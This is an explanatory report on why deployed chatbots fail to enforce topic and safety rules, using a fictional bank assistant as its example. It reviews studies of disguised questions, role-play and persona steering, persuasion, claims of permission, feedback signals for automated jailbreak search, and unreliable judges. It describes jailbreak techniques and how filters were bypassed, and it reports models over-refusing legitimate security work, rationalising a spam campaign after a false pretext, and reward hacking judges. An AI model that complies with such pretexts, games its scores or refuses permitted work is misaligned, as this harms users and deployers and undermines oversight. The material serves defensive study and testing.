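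A model that refuses most of these questions may still answer questions disguised in other ways. Lei and colleagues also show GPT-5 and Claude Opus each answering a coding question outside the assistant's purpose after a further transformation, whose details they withheld.

Some smaller models did the opposite. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.9% of the undisguised questions but 78% of the disguised ones, perhaps because the disguise itself looked suspicious. The rewriting instructions asked for a long role-play scenario that told the assistant not to refuse, and such scenarios are common in jailbreaks. The experiment therefore tested more than rewording, because an invented setting can weaken refusal by itself.

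Other results suggest that the disguise did hide the question from some models. Llama 3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 4% to 37% when an added instruction had it restate the request in its simplest form before deciding. More detailed rules helped much less with these questions. Llama refused 18% of the undisguised questions with only the first paragraph of its system prompt and 85% with six of the eight paragraphs, but it never refused more than 5% of the disguised ones with any number of paragraphs.

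Lei and colleagues call the disguised questions "adaptive" because they fit them to each assistant, but by the usual distinction this is a static test, since the rewriting model got no feedback on whether a disguise had worked. The model also received an outline of the assistant's policy and its stock refusal, so the results show that the gaps exist, but not that a searcher who doesn't know the rule could find them.

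According to the paper's results, Qwen-3 235B, Llama 3.3 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of undisguised questions and 82.96% of disguised ones. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the second figure as 70.72%, which is the increase in percentage points.

### Languages and reasoning

The disguise lowered refusal in all three languages that Lei and colleagues tested. Across the 12 open models in their main comparison, the average drop was 44 percentage points in English, 31 in Chinese and 25 in Hindi. Qwen-3 235B refused 29% of the disguised questions in English, 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi.

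Lei and colleagues wrote the disguises in English and then translated them, which may have made them less convincing. Some models also refused more questions of every kind in Hindi. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model accepted 73% of legitimate questions in English but only 49% in Hindi, so its higher refusal rate in Hindi is partly over-refusal. That doesn't apply to Qwen-3 235B, which accepted 98% of legitimate questions in Hindi. In Said and Sani's results, Claude Opus 4.5 gave safe answers more often in Hausa than in English (45% against 37%), while GPT-5.1 gave them less often in Hausa (31% against 45%).

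Lei and colleagues concluded that reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models more vulnerable, perhaps because those steps can end up justifying the request. Their results are less consistent than this conclusion suggests. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3 with reasoning on and off. Turning it on lowered refusal of undisguised questions in all five, from 97% to 38% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Refusal of disguised questions also fell in the three larger models, to between 4% and 6%, but the two smallest refused almost none in either mode.

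For the other two sizes, Alibaba's Qwen team had released separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions, and the reasoning versions did far better. At 30 billion parameters, the reasoning version refused 93% of disguised questions and the non-reasoning version refused 24%. At 4 billion, they refused 49% and 9%. The way a developer trains a model to reason seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

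### After the first success

Lei and colleagues also tested what happens after a disguise has worked once. They gave five models the role of a human resources assistant and first sent each one a disguised question that it was likely to answer. They then sent another off-topic question, either disguised or not.

One success made the next disguised question much more likely to work. Llama 3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, Phi-4's from 67% to 8% and Mistral's from 93% to 29%. Llama's refusal rate on undisguised questions also fell, from 99.6% to 53%, but Mistral and Gemma still refused nearly all of them.

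This experiment covered only one assistant, and it was unusually resistant. Llama refused 69% of the disguised questions in this role, compared with an average of 4% across all 21 roles. Part of the effect might also come from having any earlier exchange in the conversation, whatever its topic. In a separate test with the banking assistant, asking ordinary banking questions first also made some models more likely to answer an off-topic question. Even so, refusal rates measured one message at a time, in fresh conversations, may not apply once a customer has obtained one off-topic answer and asks for more in the same conversation.

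### Tests published in 2026

The models in *OffTopicEval* date from 2025 or earlier. *Compass* (2026) found a similar imbalance with rules for eight fictional organisations. It tested seven models on 5,920 queries, which included permitted requests and forbidden ones, some of them reworded to get past the rules. The models handled more than 95% of the permitted requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of the adversarial forbidden ones.

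*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) found that adding a company's rules to the system prompt reduced violations in every model in single-message tests. Violations were harder to prevent in conversations with several turns.

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with undisguised requests to which more than one company rule applied. For example, a bank customer might ask why a payment to a cryptocurrency exchange failed and whether bitcoin is a good investment at the moment. If the bank permits only the first question, the assistant should answer it and decline the second. The researchers specified in advance what the answer to each of 900 such requests had to include and leave out, and counted a failure to meet either requirement as an error.

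Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests that involved a single rule. On the combined requests, error rates for the nine models in the full test ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 27%. Longer requests were hardly more likely to cause errors than shorter ones, so length doesn't explain the difference.

These figures include over-refusals, so they aren't rates of forbidden answers. They also come from requests the researchers designed to expose mistakes. When a model instead wrote test requests directly from the company rules, the error rate on two of the chatbot models was 4%, compared with 32% for the full method. Still, requests that mix subjects are common in practice. Liu, Hu and colleagues examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 48% involved more than one rule and errors were about three times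 as common in them. Most of the customers in those cases were probably not trying to get around the rules.

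## Persona and context: why a changed role or setting weakens refusal

A chatbot may answer a forbidden question, even when it is asked openly and in the same words, if the user gives the model a new role or new information about the situation. For example, after a bank's assistant declines to answer "How do I buy bitcoin?", a customer might ask it to play a radio host who answers listeners' questions about money, then repeat the question. Another customer might ask the question after saying that they work for the bank and are checking what the assistant knows.

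Deployers' system prompts also usually give the model a role, which can affect answers that seem to have little to do with it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gives the example of a model told to act as a neurosurgeon. When a user asks how it acquired its expertise, it might describe a surgical residency instead of its training as an AI. The researchers found that the same model could disclose that it was an AI more often in one profession than in another, so a test in one role is weak evidence about how the model will behave in a different one.

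### Competing objectives

Role-play is an example of competing objectives, the second cause of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a user can write a prompt that forces the model to choose between giving the forbidden answer and producing a reply that its other training strongly discourages.

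One example is a prompt that forbids the usual phrases of a refusal, such as apologies. An instruction about phrasing looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. Most refusals begin with those phrases, so avoiding them makes the model more likely to answer.

Role-play can work similarly. A radio host who takes questions about money would answer one about bitcoin, so a model playing that host has to step out of character to decline. The request to play a host is harmless, and the bank might even permit it.

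The model is trained to follow instructions, and both the bank's ban and the customer's request to play a game are instructions. Which one it follows depends partly on how firmly the developer has trained it to put the deployer's instructions first.

When role-play succeeds, the cause may be competing objectives, where the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse, or mismatched generalisation, where the refusal training included too few role-play requests. It is hard to tell which from the model's answers. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) offers both explanations for failures in multi-turn conversations. Experiments on a model's internals can at least show whether a role affects refusal directly.

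### Experiments inside models

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers can record the activations while a model plays a role, record them again while it behaves normally, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, a pattern in the numbers that goes with the role. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model generates its answer:

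*h′* = *h* + *αv*

If the answers change, the direction influences the model's behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, and computed the direction that separates those characters from a model's default manner as a helpful assistant. They then tested 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. Steering the models towards their default manner reduced the harmful answers, and they usually still engaged with the question, but harmlessly.

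That is a very large effect, given that the question stayed the same. However, the personas came from a collection designed to make models comply, so an ordinary role would probably have less effect. The choice of character also matters, along with how far it is from the default assistant. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether a persona suppresses refusal and whether removing it brings refusal back. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 313 harmful requests. To find a "compliant persona", they compared activations under instructions to answer every question fully with activations under instructions to be evasive. They added the resulting direction at layer 20. In some runs they also removed it, using

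*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v̂*)*v̂*

where *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1 and *h* · *v̂* measures how much of it the activations contain. The table shows the results for Llama, in percentages of the 313 requests.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Persona added at layer 20, then removed there | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
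| Persona added at layer 20, removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Persona added at layer 20, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |

Adding the persona cut the refusal rate to 1.6%, but most of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful. They were typically incoherent or off-topic, so far fewer than 98% of the requests succeeded. The model still answered 50 harmless questions coherently, so the steering hadn't broken it altogether.

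The recovery to 96.8% is less impressive than it looks. Removing a direction at the layer where the researchers have just added it cancels the addition exactly:

(*h* + *αv*) − ((*h* + *αv*) · *v̂*)*v̂* = *h* − (*h* · *v̂*)*v̂*

The result at layer 22 is more informative because the added persona had already passed through later layers. Removing the persona direction there restored most of the refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. In Qwen, the persona lowered the refusal rate from 69.0% to 31.9%. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 raised the rate to 75.7%, while removing a random direction left it at 32.3%.

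These interventions show that a direction associated with compliance can suppress refusal in two small models. The researchers inserted the direction themselves, so it remains unproven that a user's role-play request has the same effect. The direction may also represent willingness to answer more than any particular character, since the instructions behind it contrasted full answers with evasion. However, it isn't simply the refusal direction reversed, because the two directions scored −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated.

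Zhong and Li conclude that the model still forms a signal to refuse and that the persona blocks it at a late stage. Strengthening refusal at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, but strengthening it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. This difference may partly reflect their choice to insert the persona at layer 20, whereas a role described in a prompt can affect the model from the first layer.

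Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used actual role-play prompts. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses a running internal state instead of attention to carry information through a text. The role-play prompts got harmful answers to 81.5% of requests. Strengthening the refusal direction at one layer lowered this to 38.0%, while suppressing the persona direction alone lowered it only to 79.5%. Doing both lowered it to 17.5%.

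Strengthening refusal at several layers did better, lowering the success rate of role-play attacks to 30.0%. The same change lowered the success rate of an attack that dictates the start of the answer from 98.0% to 5.0%. With refusal strengthened, 169 of 200 role-play answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but some then gave the harmful information. Role-play may be harder to stop because the role stays in the conversation while the model writes, so it can influence the rest of the answer after a cautious opening.

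This may also explain why removing the persona was enough for Zhong and Li but not for Bosco and Srinivasan. Zhong and Li removed something they had added to an ordinary request, while Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed one effect of a role that the prompt still described.

The combined fix failed on two models with other designs, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. On Mistral 7B, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play from 63.5% to 78.0%. In a separately adjusted version, both changes together lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0%. Persona and refusal thus seem to be partly separate influences in some small open models, but their relationship varies from model to model. None of these experiments tested a topic rule like the bank's, where the system prompt bans a harmless subject.

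### Persuasion

The setting of a request includes who is asking and why. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, a 2026 study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on, how to make six regulated substances.

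For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the pair for unity, for example, the person asking was either the model's sister or a stranger. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, for a total of 126,000.

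| Principle | Compliance with control prompt (%) | Compliance with persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47 | 83 |
| Unity | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 |

Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly so in 19. The matched controls make this good evidence that the setting matters. But 51.3% isn't a typical success rate, because the researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied.

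The figures can't be used to rank the principles either, because the effect of each depended heavily on how the researchers worded it. Commitment had the largest effect, but its prompt followed an exchange in which the model had answered an easier, related question, while the control had no earlier exchange. Some of the increase may therefore come from the related material in the conversation rather than from a tendency to stay consistent.

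In an earlier study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion had raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models may be more resistant, but the earlier study also included an easier request, to insult the user. The reasoning models' traces sometimes mentioned the user's flattery, but persuasion still worked overall. Meincke and colleagues think the models picked up these tendencies from human writing, in which people defer to experts and do favours for relatives, though they acknowledge they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

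### Claims of permission in real use

People who misuse models often need only a simple pretext. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected prompt logs from computers on which people had used AI tools for malicious projects. In August 2026, Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reported that claiming to have permission was enough most of the time. Claims to own the equipment in question were among the most common.

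In one log, a model objected to a bulk email campaign because the recipients had never signed up to the service named in the emails. The operator then said the service had once had about 50 million users. The model accepted that the recipients were those users and withdrew its objection. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

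The logs show that unsupported claims work outside the laboratory, but not how often. Talos gives no success rate, and people who gave up after an early refusal probably left less evidence. The logs also come from cybercrime, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the computer, so a model that refused every such request would be useless to the people who protect computers.

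### When the context is true

Context should change some answers. A customer who says the bank has blocked a payment has given a good reason to discuss a cryptocurrency exchange, and an assistant that ignored this would do its job worse. A stated profession or purpose is often true and relevant, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a failure.

Models sometimes refuse more often when users truthfully say that they are authorised. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an official competition, so all the requests were legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 21.8% of the requests in which a student mentioned being authorised or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of the rest.

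Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they wanted something sensitive. To check this, the researchers rewrote the refused requests without mentioning authorisation, and the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that mentioning authorisation did make refusal more likely, though some refused requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

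In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), adding an unverifiable claim of authority to harmless questions also made four small open models refuse more of them. The effect was much weaker in German than in French.

A claim of permission can raise or lower the chance of an answer, depending on the model, the request and the language. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks because attackers use them often. If that is right, much of the harm falls on honest users. An attacker can drop a claim that backfires and try another, while an honest professional may not realise that their explanation caused the refusal.

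### Long conversations

A role or setting can also emerge gradually. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and measured how far the models moved from their default manner. The models stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened even though the simulated users weren't trying to jailbreak them.

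A model's manner depended mostly on what the user had just written, and the length of the conversation by itself doesn't seem to be the main cause of the change. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how far a model was from its default, but only about 10% of the variation in how much it had moved since its previous answer. Earlier turns still had an indirect effect, because they influenced what the user wrote. A long conversation about lost cards would probably have little effect on the bank's assistant, while a shorter one with a customer in distress about debt might have more.

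When the researchers gave a model a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next, the model gave harmful answers more often the further the role had made it drift from its default. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. Preventing the activations from moving too far cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no loss in tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. This method requires access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have.

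Long conversations also let a user, or an automated attacker, build on earlier answers. In Lei and colleagues' two-turn test, one off-topic answer made the next more likely. *Speak Out of Turn* attributes part of the problem to safety training that contained few multi-turn conversations, though that was in 2024 and developers may have added more since.

A longer conversation can also give the model reasons to object. In another of the logs, a man who said he was testing his own network's defences got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. As he asked for help with it, he revealed that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, and the model objected repeatedly, but it had already built the basic tool by then.

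### What a topic rule can do about unverifiable claims

The order in which a customer provides information can matter even when a model has clear rules. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that compare written criteria with verified records to approve or deny routine requests, such as insurance claims. They created 130 requests that the criteria clearly ruled out because one item, such as a receipt, was missing. They then added a made-up customer statement that supplied the missing item. The prompt labelled this statement as unverified.

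Seven combinations of model and reasoning setting received the statement either within the original request or as a separate message after a reply of "Noted." Six of them approved the request more often when the statement came separately, five by 5 to 22 percentage points and the other by 43. A repeat of the experiment confirmed the effect in only four of the seven. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more capable model that the researchers tested separately, approved none of the requests, although it had helped select them.

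Arguments, emotional appeals and insults that added no new facts raised approvals by at most 3.1 points. This effect was far smaller than in the Wharton study, perhaps because these models had explicit criteria and a record to consult. The result suggests that a model with a clear rule may be more vulnerable to a false fact that appears to satisfy the rule than to pressure to ignore it.

Telling the models to treat everything the customer writes as unverified cut approvals of claims sent after a denial to 5.2% or less in three of the four model families. But it also made Claude Haiku 5.5 approve fewer requests when the records did contain the missing item.

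The bank's ban on discussing cryptocurrency makes no exceptions, even for employees, so the assistant doesn't need to judge whether a customer really works for the bank. The bank can write that the rule applies whoever asks and whatever role the assistant is playing, though the model may still fail to follow the instruction. General safety policies often can't be this simple, because the same information may be appropriate for a doctor or security researcher but not for everyone.

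If the bank does want an exception for employees, the assistant shouldn't decide who qualifies. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to test the user with its own questions. Claude declined, and ChatGPT set a test but said the answers couldn't prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama set questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the researchers had prepared the answers from public information.

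This didn't appear to give the user any extra access. Qwen and Mistral generated replies stating that their verdict changed nothing, which is weaker evidence than a test of their behavior, but Llama later refused requests for secrets such as passwords to other services. Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each model rather than a rate over many trials. Their recommendation that proof of identity must come from outside the conversation doesn't depend on that rate, however. The bank could have employees log in and let its own software, not the model, decide which rule applies.

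The bank can check some facts in the same way. Its records show whether it blocked a payment to a cryptocurrency exchange, so the assistant can look that up before answering. But the assistant cannot check why a customer wants to know how to buy bitcoin. If a rule permits the explanation for research but not for investment, anyone can get it by saying "research", so the bank has to decide whether to accept that.

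## The success signal

A searcher, whether a person or a program, can reword a question and change its setting in an enormous number of ways. To do better than guessing, the searcher has to learn from failed attempts. The success signal is whatever the searcher observes after a query that indicates how close the query came to a bypass.

### Forms of feedback

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and distinguished attackers by how much they can see. Some have the whole model, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Others can only send it messages and see its output, with or without probabilities. A deployed chatbot may reveal even less, because a filter can replace the answer with a stock refusal. The table lists the signals from most to least revealing.

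| Signal | What a searcher sees after one message to the bank's assistant | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How a small change to each part of the message would affect the chance of an answer | Anyone with the model's parameters |
| Probabilities or classifier scores | The topic filter's estimate that the message is about cryptocurrency, such as 91% | The deployer, and some users of developer interfaces |
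| Full text of the answer | A refusal, a hint, or a partial or complete explanation | Every user |
| One bit | Whether the system blocked the message | A user who gets the same stock reply every time |

A gradient is a list of slopes. If the numbers *x*₁ to *xₙ* represent a message and *f* is the probability that the model starts to answer it, the gradient is

(∂*f*/∂*x*₁, …, ∂*f*/∂*xₙ*)

and it gives the effect on *f* of a small change in each number. That is a great deal of information from one query, but it is awkward to use with text. There is no word slightly further along than "buy", so the search has to jump to the nearest real word, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

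A classifier score is easier to use. If a rewrite lowers the bank filter's estimate from 97% to 85%, it has helped, even if the filter still blocks the message. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four separate filters, their search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. A bank customer wouldn't have that score, so those attacks had more information than most real ones would.

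The text of an answer can be more useful than a number because it may show what went wrong. Nasr and colleagues found the model's probabilities unhelpful for their search. They instead used its replies and a score from 1 to 10 that a separate model gave each attempt.

An ordinary user sees the text of the answer but none of the signals listed above it in the table. If a filter returns the same message every time it blocks a question, as Google's did for election questions to Gemini, the user learns only one bit of information from that message, which is that the question was blocked.

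Deployers who test their own systems can see much more. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that it uses to look for prompt injections in its Atlas browser. It gets richer feedback than pass or fail, including the defending model's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to outside users. OpenAI hopes this will help it find attacks before outsiders do. The bank could likewise show the filter's scores to its testers but not to customers.

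### The plateau problem

Suppose the bank's filter blocks any message it rates at least 80% likely to be about cryptocurrency. A customer tries three versions of the bitcoin question, which the filter rates at 97%, 91% and 82%. The customer gets the same refusal each time, so they can't tell that the third version came closest to getting through.

A search normally keeps its best attempts and varies them. If the only signal is one bit, success or failure, and every attempt fails, no attempt looks better than another. This is the plateau problem. Nasr and colleagues note that such a score makes the search essentially random.

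Random search can be very slow. If one variant in 10,000 gets through, it takes 10,000 attempts on average to find one. A lock with four dials also has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who can tell only whether it has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicked at the right digit, 40 attempts would be enough.

A chatbot's answers often provide something like those clicks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used a five-level scale for how far an answer complies with a request. At level 1, the bank's assistant would openly decline to explain how to buy bitcoin. At level 2, it would seem to engage but avoid the question, perhaps by describing how to pay a company abroad. At level 3, it might mention that people use an exchange but leave out most of the steps. At level 4, it would give the steps with disclaimers, and at level 5, it would give them without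 disclaimers.

A customer who gets a level 2 reply to one version and level 1 replies to the rest has a reason to keep working on that version. But the difference may be misleading, because when the model itself declines, its wording varies anyway, and a gentler refusal may be no closer to an answer.

Even plain refusals can give the searcher a graded signal if the question is repeated, since a model's refusals aren't always consistent. A wording that gets an answer 3 times in 20 is probably better than one that gets none. But measuring small differences this way takes many messages. A wording that works 15% of the time will fail all 20 tries about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04).

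Another option is to test each version on an easier request. If the assistant refuses every version of "How do I buy bitcoin?", the customer could use the same roles and settings to ask who invented bitcoin, which the assistant might sometimes answer. Any version that gets an answer is worth trying on the original question, but it may not work there. Counting the easier answer as a bypass would be goal substitution.

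In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection, using a language model that they trained on its own scores. All the model's attempts did badly until midway through training, when a few partly worked. It then rapidly refined these into a precise attack. Against other defences, its scores rose more gradually.

### A search with one bit per message

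A plateau makes search harder but not impossible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) develops attacks on AI systems so that companies can improve their defences. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack whose only feedback is whether a filter blocked each message. It succeeded against two of the strongest filters in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and found only one fully successful attack.

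The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filter, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's, so each query cost at most a twentieth of a cent. Random search had failed completely, even against basic filters.

AISI then tried the attacks on harmful questions that the search had not used. An unblocked message doesn't guarantee a useful answer, so AISI scored the answers by checking for specific technical details. The average score against Anthropic's system rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic additional prompting. The average against OpenAI's filter was 75.6%.

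The low dollar cost understates the difficulty of the attack, which took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The number of queries is also a serious obstacle for an outsider, who would need 15 months to send 660,000 messages at one a minute, day and night. A search like this also triggers the filter many times. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, but it expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. It recommends that companies monitor many messages together.

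The attack also targeted only the filters. To get past the main models' own refusals, AISI used a basic jailbreak that people had already found.

The bank's filter is probably much weaker than either of these, so a search might need far fewer messages. The bank would also pay for most of those messages. Hiding the filter's scores from customers is still sensible, but the AISI result means the bank can't rely on hiding them to prevent a search.

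### The judge as a stand-in for success

It is easy to tell whether a filter has blocked a message, but deciding whether an answer explains how to buy bitcoin takes judgment. A customer can read the answer and decide. A program that sends thousands of messages needs an automated judge, usually another language model, to score each answer. The search then looks for messages that get high scores, but a high score may not mean that a message got past the topic rule.

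The judge's score for a variant *x* can be written as

*J*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) + *E*(*x*)

where *S* is the score that a careful person would give and *E* is the judge's error. A search keeps the variants with the highest *J*. Some will have a high *S*, but others will have a high *E*, and trying more variants gives the search more chances to find a large error.

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 4% of failed answers. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false success among *n* failed answers would be

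1 − 0.96ⁿ

If a judge mislabels 4% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 56% for 20 failures and 98% for 100. Real errors aren't independent. Most judges recognise a plain refusal, but a judge that mistakes an evasive answer for a success once may do so again, and a search will tend to produce more similar answers.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a harmless example from training a model to answer reasoning questions. Another model, given the correct solutions, judged its answers. The model being trained began to produce only empty openings, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judge kept marking them correct.

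In later tests on one set of questions, GPT-4o accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer 29% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet did so 0.5% of the time, though both models are now old. Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem in their own judges by adding 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to the training data. This also worked on openings that were not in that data, so a developer can repair a weakness like this once someone notices it.

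Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied it with an automated search that rewrote a model's system prompt to raise a judge's score. In one task, the model had to connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, such as "step" and "game" in "step up your game". It also had to list reasons each link might be invalid. The judge received these objections along with the chain, so an honest list could lead it to reject a link.

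In one run, the search found a prompt that told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt. The judge gave the resulting answers an average score of 0.63, but their true score was 0.24.

Part of this gap comes from how Biddulph and Carroll defined the true score. It is the average of two scores, one for the chain with all commentary removed and one for honest self-criticism, which the new prompt discouraged. The true score was 0.24, so even if the answers got zero for self-criticism, the chains averaged at most 0.48. The confident commentary therefore seems to have raised the judge's score by at least 0.15.

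In most of the runs, including this one, Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the models proposing new prompts for strategies that exploit the score, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. So the result doesn't show how often a search would find such a flaw without that request. But they also trained models directly on the judge's scores without asking for exploits, and many of these models learned to exploit the scoring too.

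A search against the bank's assistant could go wrong in the same way. It might find a wording that makes the assistant begin "Here is a complete guide to buying bitcoin" but then only recommend a financial adviser. If the judge gives too much weight to the opening, the search will record a bypass and look for more answers like it.

### Judge errors in jailbreak research

Nasr and colleagues warn that automated raters can be unreliable because they are models themselves, and a search can find ways to fool them. In one of their experiments, an attacker had to make a model produce a particular phrase. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which scored highly because language models tend to echo repeated text, but the result was no real evidence about the defence.

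*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured judges' errors using 6,642 answers that people had labelled. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges were on average only slightly better than chance. All the answers had already passed a different judge, which removed most obvious refusals and made the task unusually hard. The four judges would do better on a typical mixture of answers, but this result is still relevant to the successes that a search reports, because those answers have also passed a judge.

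The judge's errors distorted results most for Best-of-N, an attack that can send up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. The study corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. For example, if a judge reports success on 80% of requests but only 25% of those successes are real, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

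Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict. Collecting several apparent successes for each request helped more, since it raised the chance that at least one was real.

### Content checks and human checks

Early jailbreak studies often counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase as a success. This method can overcount successes. In one set of 330 test answers from GPT-4o mini, none was an explicit refusal. A judge that looked only for refusals would count all 330 as successful jailbreaks, but human labelers counted only 73.

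This judge also makes the opposite error. If an answer opened with an apology and then explained everything, the judge would count it as a refusal, and a search that relied on the judge would discard a real bypass.

A content check looks for the information that the request asked for. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge that treats an answer as a refusal if it gives no specific information that would help with the request. JADES, a later judge, divides a request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores using weights. For the bitcoin question, a tester might use these:

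| Smaller question | Weight | Score for "Use an exchange" | Score for "Here is a complete guide. Please consult an adviser." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can I buy bitcoin? | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| How do I pay for it? | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| How do I store it? | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.4** | **0** |

JADES counts a total of 0.25 or more as at least a partial success, so the first answer would pass and the second would not. The bank should also count wrong information as a success, since giving it breaks the bank's rule too. This kind of score makes a plateau less likely, because a partial answer scores higher than an empty one.

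*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the 330 answers and on another 400 that included refusals. JADES wrongly passed the smallest share of failed answers, 3.9% in the first set and 5.8% in the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7% on the first set, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Both judges used the same underlying model, so the difference comes from the method. The developers of JADES created the second set, which may have favoured it, but JADES also did best on the first.

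Even an error rate of 3.9% is too high for a search that produces thousands of answers, so people still need to check the apparent successes. Nasr and colleagues manually verified all their attacks to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. Manual checking is practical because people need to read only the answers the judge passed. It won't find bypasses the judge missed, though, so a tester should also read a sample of the rejected answers.

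People also make mistakes when they label answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of their paid annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

Someone should read some of the attempts while the search is running, because by the end it may have used its whole query budget on fooling the judge. In Biddulph and Carroll's study, the prompts that led to reward hacking usually gave instructions for the trick in plain language, so a reader could have spotted them. When they had a model remove those instructions, the judge's scores fell and the true scores rose.

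## How search finds a bypass without being told the rule

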